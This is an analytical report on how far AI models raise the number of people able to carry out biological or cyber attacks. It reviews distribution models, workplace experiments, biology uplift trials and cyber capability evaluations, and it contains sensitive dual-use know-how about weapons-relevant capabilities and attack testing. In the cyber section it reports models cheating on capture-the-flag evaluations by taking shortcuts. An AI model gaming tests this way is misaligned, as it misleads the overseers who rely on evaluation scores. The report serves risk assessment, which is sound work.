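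Suppose skill among 100 million people follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If a task requires skill 4 standard deviations above the average, about 3,200 people can do it. If AI lowers the requirement to 3, about 135,000 can, or 43 times as many. For an easier task, lowering the requirement from 2 to 1 raises the count from 2.3 million to 15.9 million, or 7 times as many. The easier task gains far more people, but the count for the harder task grows by a larger factor because a bell curve thins out faster further from the average.

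The factor of 43 depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve's far end, or tail. A logistic curve is another bell-shaped distribution, and near the middle it looks much like the normal one. With the same average and the same standard deviation, the two give these counts:

| Minimum skill | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,200 | 71,000 |
| 3 | 135,000 | 431,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
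| 1 | 15.9 million | 14.0 million |

When the task requires a minimum skill of 1 or 2 standard deviations above the mean, the normal and logistic curves give numbers of capable people that differ by less than 15%. At 4, the logistic curve gives 22 times as many as the normal curve, but lowering the minimum to 3 multiplies the logistic number by only 6. If an analyst knows from a reliable head count that 3,200 people can do the task today, lowering the minimum by one standard deviation would raise that number to 135,000 under the normal curve and about 19,000 under the logistic curve.

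Nobody has measured the tail of the distribution for any of these tasks. On the normal curve, only about one person in 32,000 is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, so a test of 10,000 people chosen at random would probably find nobody above that level. Nor does anyone know how many standard deviations a given AI model would take off the minimum. If it lowered the minimum from 4 to 3.5 instead of 3, about 23,000 people would be above it on the normal curve.

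The distribution of a specialised skill may also not follow one smooth curve. People learn laboratory techniques through training, so there may be a large hump of people with almost no skill and a small hump of specialists, with few people in between. If so, a modest improvement in AI would add some weaker specialists and hardly anyone else. Further improvement would add very few people until the minimum skill needed fell to the edge of the large hump, when the count would rise suddenly. Extrapolating from the small early increases would miss that rise and give false reassurance.

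*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares lone biohackers, scientists and governments as possible sources of a biological attack. It assumes that actors' power follows a power law rather than a normal curve, with a few extremely powerful actors and very many weak ones. Under a power law, halving the power required for a task multiplies the number of capable actors by the same factor however high the requirement was, whereas under a normal curve the factor is larger for rarer feats.

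Their main result is that when a task has many steps, a successful attack probably comes from a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. In an invented example, a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 50% chance, and 100 weak actors try for every strong actor who does. If the task has ten steps, the strong actor has about a 35% chance of success, and the 100 weak actors can expect about 0.1 successes between them. With five steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 59%, but the weak actors can expect about three successes. If AI takes over some of the steps, its users have fewer to complete themselves, so it could shift the danger towards weaker actors without making them better at the remaining steps.

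### Novices, experts and the workplace evidence

So far we have assumed that AI lowers the minimum skill needed by the same amount for everyone. In practice, it might narrow the gap between novices and experts, because it supplies explanations, standard methods and troubleshooting that experts already have. Or it might widen the gap, because experts ask better questions, notice wrong answers and know how to act on right ones, while a novice may follow a confidently stated wrong answer to the end.

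Both stories are reasonable, and workplace experiments can test them on larger samples than studies of harmful tasks can. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant read several sources about a business problem and wrote a reply to an imaginary boss that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group received an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

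Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. The AI assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.834 among the more educated, which shrank the gap to 0.139. In the chat logs, participants with more education gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained. The experiment showed signs of both patterns, but levelling was much stronger.

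With some assumptions, these averages can be converted into a head count. Suppose that scores in every group follow a normal curve with the same spread, and that the pass mark is two standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI. The assistant would then raise the pass rate from about 2% to 22% among the less educated, and from 7% to 27% among the more educated. This multiplies the pass rate by much more for the less educated, but both groups gain about 20 percentage points, so most of the newly capable people would come from whichever group was larger.

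Earlier experiments within particular occupations also mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Cruces and colleagues summarise several of them. In a 2023 experiment with 444 professionals, Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT improved the quality of written work and that weaker writers gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, on tasks that suited the AI, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

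In other studies, AI helped the more skilled people more. A 2026 study of more than 160,000 software developers found that the productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, although three earlier field experiments had found the opposite. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI business adviser did no better on average, because the stronger performers gained and the weaker ones lost. In a university debating competition, the better debaters gained more.

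*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments that measured who benefits from AI. The gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed in seven, including those on advertising copy, customer support and taxi driving, and widened in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. The tasks are so different that counting papers is a poor way to settle whether AI narrows or widens the gap.

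*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, explains the split better. Levelling tends to occur when the AI supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. Brynjolfsson's assistant had learned from the conversations of successful support agents, so it passed their practices on to novices. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to decide which parts to follow. The consultants also had one task that the AI was bad at, and those who used it for that task were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

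Someone using a general chatbot for a harmful task is usually closer to the entrepreneur's position than to the support agent's, because no employer has selected the advice and checked that it works. How much this matters depends on how easily the user can test an answer. A novice can reject many bad answers about software by running the code, but laboratory advice is much harder to check. On this reasoning, AI should narrow the gap between novices and experts earlier in cyber attacks than in biology. More reliable models should also narrow the gap in tasks where experts now have the advantage.

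Expertise can mean skill at using AI as well as knowledge of a subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject either with a language model or with traditional resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much the AI helped. The best predictor was skill at getting answers out of the model, sorting them and checking them. People without that skill gained little or did worse, though giving participants maps of the concepts reduced the differences. If the same holds for harmful tasks, a count based only on degrees will miss some people who are close to being able to carry them out. A novice could also learn this skill much faster than they could earn a doctorate.

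None of these experiments selected people for persistence or tested them on work lasting months; participants in Argentina took 21 minutes on average. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that randomised trials often lack realism because their settings are controlled and artificial. Such trials also mostly measure average performance, whereas the number of people who can carry out a dangerous task depends on the few whose ability is near the high minimum it requires. The workplace evidence is useful for predicting which kinds of help novices can use, but much weaker for predicting how many will complete a difficult harmful task.

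### How each pattern changes the count

To compare levelling with amplifying, we can use two populations instead of one. In this example, 100 million members of the public have an average skill of 0, and 100,000 trained people have an average of 3. Skill in each group follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. We assume that a levelling AI system adds 1 to the skill of the public and 0.25 to that of trained people, while an amplifying system adds 0.25 to the public and 1 to trained people. The table shows how many people in total can do a hard task and a still harder one.

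| | Minimum skill of 4 | Minimum skill of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 19,000 | 2,300 |
| Levelling AI | 158,000 | 7,200 |
| Amplifying AI | 59,000 | 16,000 |

If a task requires a skill of at least 4, a levelling system adds more capable people than an amplifying one. About 86% of the people who can then do the task come from the public, while with an amplifying system about 85% are trained. That difference matters if, as Amodei suspects, specialists are less likely than other people to misuse their skill. But if the task requires at least 5, the amplifying system produces more than twice as many capable people as the levelling one, because almost no member of the public is close enough for one extra unit of skill to be sufficient. Evidence that experts gain more from AI should therefore reduce concern about moderately hard tasks but increase it about the hardest ones.

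As AI improves, it can also first narrow the gap between weak and strong workers and then widen it again. In Benzell and Myers' model, a job consists of tasks, and a worker hands a task to the AI only when the AI is better at it. In one version, output is the square root of the product of the worker's two skill levels. For example, a strong worker with skills of 4 and 9 produces 6, and a weak worker with skills of 1 and 4 produces 2. An AI system that does the first task at level 4 raises the weak worker's output to 4 and leaves the strong worker's at 6, which halves the gap. If the system reaches level 16, both workers use it, and the strong worker produces 12 and the weak worker 8. The gap is back to 4 because the workers still differ in skill at the second task, which the AI does not do.

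Suppose a harmful task requires an output of 5. At first only the strong worker can do it, and this is still true when the AI reaches level 4, where the gap between the workers is smallest. The weak worker becomes able to do it when the AI reaches level 6.25, when the gap is widening again. An experiment comparing the level 4 and level 6.25 systems would show that the upgrade raised the strong worker's output by 1.5 and the weak worker's by only 1, even though it made the weak worker capable of the task. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that novices remain harmless.

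This example assumes that a worker who is better at one task is also better at the other. But people who are strong at one task can instead be weak at the other. AI may then help the more productive worker first if that worker is weak at the task it automates, as with a skilled experimentalist who cannot write software.

### When AI does the whole task

If an AI system can carry out every step of a task, the user's skill at those steps stops mattering. In Benzell and Myers' model, workers produce the same output once AI exceeds all of them at every task, provided they are alike in whatever cannot be automated. In the threshold model, the minimum skill falls to the skill needed to obtain and instruct the system. The number of people who can do the task then depends on how many have access to the system and how many of those can obtain everything else the task needs.

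Suppose one in 100 of the 100 million people has unrestricted access to such a system. A million people could then carry out a purely digital task, whatever the shape of the skill curve. If the task also needs a laboratory, and one in 100 of the people with access has a laboratory, the number is 10,000. Further gains in the AI's intelligence would not increase that number much, but cheaper laboratories or wider access to the system would.

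Cruces and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on an AI assistant produced strong work even when they engaged little with the problem. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored only 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, compared with a gain of 1.242 while using it. If harmful tasks are similar, many of the people AI makes capable would stay capable only while they had access to it.

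## Measuring what AI adds in biology

Researchers measure how much AI raises people's chances of success in biology by running uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to AI, so a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to AI.

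### How a trial's design affects its result

A trial's result depends heavily on who takes part. A trial of complete beginners can show no uplift even if the same AI system would help a technician a great deal, and a trial of experts can show little because many of them would succeed without it.

The comparison group can usually use the internet, but search engines now show AI-written answers, which researchers have to keep out. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told their comparison group to use a search setting that hides these answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked every AI tool they knew of, but four of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported using AI occasionally. Any AI use in the comparison group makes AI look less useful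 than it is. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues stopped everyone from sending emails or posting questions on forums. Outside a trial, a beginner could ask a knowledgeable person, and would then probably gain less from a chatbot.

Giving both groups a key document can completely hide the effect of AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outperformed novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology problems. For the eighth, a long virology design problem, they gave both groups the published paper that described the central method, and the novices without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have been most useful for finding the paper.

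Trials also differ in what counts as success. In some, participants write a plan, which takes hours or days, but a grader then has to judge whether it would work. In others, participants do the laboratory work, which shows directly whether they succeed. However, this takes weeks, and so few people may finish that researchers cannot distinguish a helpful AI system from a useless one.

Small samples are also a problem in studies of written plans. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 that it published in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists with doctorates who had the model against three who had only the internet. If graders had simply passed or failed each plan, and all seven chemists with the model had passed but only one of the other three had, the difference would still not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

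A long trial is out of date by the time it is published. Righetti, who worked on Hong and colleagues' trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Newer models have tended to be better at everything, so a published trial probably understates what current models add.

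### Knowledge tests

The weakest evidence about uplift comes from tests that involve no human user. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. A correct answer must identify every true statement in a list, so guessing rarely works. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and the virologists 22.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. A working virologist can ask a colleague or run another experiment, so the comparison probably exaggerates the model's advantage.

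The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern in the institute's own tests. Models first outperformed biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, whose average was 44%. By mid-2025, models also outperformed experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work.

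A novice still has to get the answer out of the model and recognise it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well novices do this with o3 and other models from the first half of 2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people who could program worked on longer computing problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

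Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. They summarise this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

In many of the tests, the models did better alone than with a novice. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice. The gap between a model's score alone and a novice's score with AI may shrink as people gain experience with AI. Ten people are also too few to show how large the gap is for novices in general.

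### Written plans

Early trials of written plans found that AI added little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants, in which any improvement was mild and not statistically significant. It also cites a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without a language model.

The UK AI Security Institute later found a large effect when it asked people without relevant expertise to write a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute grades the protocols that models write on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. The institute has tried selected protocols in a laboratory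 to check the scale, which makes its judgements of feasibility more credible than an expert's impression alone.

The number of people this adds again depends on the baseline. If 2% of people could write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 9% could with AI. If half could without AI, about 82% could with it.

Developers have published less, and their trials are smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, so the developer did not grade its own trial. But graders who add up marks for separate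 steps will overrate a plan in which one step would fail, because the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step.

### The wet-laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. Earlier wet-laboratory studies had tested at most ten people or covered only short tasks. This one had 153 participants from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

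All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

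The participants attempted five tasks that represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence of steps. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

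Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both rates were well below the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became significant. This result calls for some caution because leaving out people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, and a trial with many outcomes will often produce a significant difference by chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells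 about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks after seeing the results. Their statistical model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the success rate, but the model estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps.

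People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, gives 16 of 17. The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four. A handful of quick learners could therefore put their group ahead at nearly every step. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI had helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

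### What nine completions can rule out

The main result is imprecise because there were only nine completions in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

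The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same nine completions gives a range for the effect of AI, from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. The results rule out the rise of nearly 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial. They are also evidence against a rise of 10 points, the threshold in Righetti's bioterrorism model, at least for these participants and AI models over eight weeks. But Righetti's threshold concerns science graduates, and most of these participants had not finished a degree.

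The trial could easily have missed a rise of two percentage points, which would be 20,000 more people in every million. However, those extra people could only complete the core sequence in somebody else's laboratory, which is far short of making a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and kept the tasks separate, so participants never had to combine the stages into one project.

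The internet group's result is also useful because people who disagreed about the effect of AI had also disagreed about the baseline. Five out of 76 is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 14%, but it is the best available figure for what novices with a laboratory and two months can do without AI.

### Why the gains on paper did not carry over

AI helped much more with writing than with laboratory work, and for novices using mid-2025 models, the size of the trial cannot explain all of that gap. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.7, as it did for the institute's protocol writers, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, and the trial's results rule out an effect that large.

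The usual explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, and some evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they needed to watch somebody do the work. The group with AI also lost confidence in its usefulness between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

But the results for individual tasks only partly support this explanation. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, which required them to work out which DNA fragments and materials to use. The models often answered these questions incorrectly. People with AI submitted their first requests for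 materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Much of the difficulty was therefore a lack of correct information, which a better model could supply.

If so, the age of the models matters. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and most of the work relied on earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested models released up to October 2025, found that they could retrieve the right genetic sequences but still struggled to complete a comparable design task from start to finish. In a later project, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments. This is evidence that newer models can learn from laboratory results, but the project did not test whether a beginner could carry out the model's ideas.

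Another trial could show how much the age of the models matters, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a wet-laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relies on Hong and colleagues for this question. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release.

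Participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. More practice might not have helped, since people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Neither result comes from randomly assigning how much people used AI, so neither shows whether more use helps. People may ask more questions because they are struggling, or because they are determined, which could also make them more likely to succeed.

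The trial supports estimating a small increase in N among novices using mid-2025 models. The increase could be larger with 2026 models, particularly for tasks where earlier models gave wrong information, but no one has directly measured how much larger.

### Trained users

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This would increase the number of teams able to cause the most severe harm.

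Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. This does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because Anthropic also writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Its evidence includes signs that Mythos 5 could save even specialists a lot of time, but this does not show that a graduate would succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for safeguards, but a CB-1 designation is not a measurement that N has risen.

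Evidence about experts comes mostly from red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that more than a dozen experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 and found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, the assessors judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

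The same summary describes a trial in which people used AI to write virology protocols. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but had a worse result, which suggests that chance and the choice of participants strongly influence these averages.

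Small reductions in the average number of critical failures per protocol can greatly raise the chance that a protocol has none. If failures were independent, about one protocol in 740 would have none at an average of 6.6, about one in 74 at an average of 4.3, and about one in 7 at an average of 2. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common than this at every average. Complete protocols may therefore start to appear with little warning after a trial that found none.

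Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 put more emphasis on teams. In one, each of five teams included a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. In another, six biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a beneficial problem, to see whether they could match the world's leading specialists. Red-teamers who tested the model on chemical weapons rated its help as close to a specialist's in a few areas, but they also found arithmetic errors, over-optimistic plans and difficulty going beyond published work.

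Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts, although it thinks this may now be possible in a few areas. It also expects that the model could speed up expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. Anthropic was assessing its own product, using small exercises on paper and at a computer. But it has a commercial reason to avoid finding that its model could help such teams, which makes that finding harder to dismiss. The company released the general-use version, Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict advanced biology, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes similar restrictions.

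No one appears to have published a wet-laboratory trial of uplift among trained users, the group Anthropic is most concerned about in relation to new weapons. Righetti explains that such trials would be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in the established procedures used to test novices.

The closest laboratory evidence is the 2026 project in which AI models designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to CSIS, the researchers generated thousands of candidates, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 working viruses. Only about one in eighteen tested designs worked, even after experts had filtered the candidates. A laboratory that can test hundreds of designs can make good use of a model with that success rate, but a novice who can make only one attempt would probably not get a working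 virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that AI-designed viral genomes have stayed close to those of known viruses, and that nobody has published a laboratory demonstration of a new human pathogen designed by AI from start to finish.

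## Measuring what AI adds in cyber attacks

Unlike in the biology trials, where AI advised the people doing the work, a model can do much of a cyber attack itself, because it can read code, run commands, look at the result and try again. Researchers therefore mostly measure what a model completes alone once given a goal. These tests also provide indirect evidence about novices, because if a model can finish a task from one plain instruction, its user is limited mainly by access to the model, a route into the target, and the risk of detection.

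Most of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the flag, so researchers can repeat a challenge many times cheaply.

### Tasks graded by human experience

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its short challenges into four bands by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest band is for technical people who are not security experts. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, practitioner tasks require more, and expert tasks typically require over ten years.

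In 2023, the best models were only beginning to complete apprentice tasks. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks at the end of that month, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These differences are too small to rank the two models.

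The scores also depend on how much computing the AI Security Institute (AISI) allows, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the Mythos Preview tests, the limit was 50 million tokens for each attempt at a practitioner or expert task and 2.5 million for the easier bands, so scores from different bands are not directly comparable. AISI has since found that scores under a fixed limit can understate what a model can do. Cheating can make scores overstate it, because a model that gets the flag by a shortcut has not shown the skill that the challenge was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

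Although the bands' names describe people, passing most expert tasks does not make a model equivalent to a professional with ten years' experience. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, in a system that somebody has already chosen and prepared.

### A simulated attack from start to finish

To see whether models can combine these skills, AISI built two larger tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

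Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than half of the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds results for GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed that range, which concerns industrial control systems.

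Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The results therefore show that both models can sometimes finish the attack, but they do not show that the newer Mythos Preview is more reliable than GPT-5.5.

In a chain this long, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole chain. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. An attacker who can start again can succeed with lower reliability at each step. At 30% per attempt, three independent attempts give about a 66% chance of at least one success.

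AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would have improved the results. The Decoder's *Standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that no model solved "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit below that would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could solve it with more tokens.

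### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability on AISI's short cyber tasks.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

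AISI cannot answer the question with its current tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

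The estimate of 4.7 months is better supported. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. As of early October 2026, AISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate for cyber tasks.

Even a well-measured trend does not reliably predict when a particular attack becomes possible. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 20 hours would take about 29 months. Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range much sooner than that after Sonnet 4.5, although it succeeded less than 80% of the time and had forty times the token budget. An attacker may accept a lower success rate and a larger budget.

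### Results on later models

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges that use current commercial software and hardware. Nobody had planted a flaw in these products, so in some cases the model had to discover a new one. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

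| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is hard for a model. As the last row shows, Astra was hardly any better than Sol at evasion, though it was far better at carrying an attack through. If this holds outside the test, detection may still stop an attacker whose model can handle most other parts of an attack.

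Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one whose owner has closed off the usual weaknesses. However, in a separate OpenAI assessment described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened kernel (the core of an operating system) within 12 hours. Testers use the word "hardened" for different things, and treating Irregular's result as a lasting limit would be unwise.

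### People with and without AI

Few researchers have compared people who attack test systems with AI to people who do so without it. The best evidence is a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). In the trial, 157 participants in different skill tiers attempted three attack chains. Half could use AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

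AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but these differences were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

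An 18-point increase would be important if real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If half of the participants were novices, there would be about 39 in each group, and a difference would have to reach roughly 15 to 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

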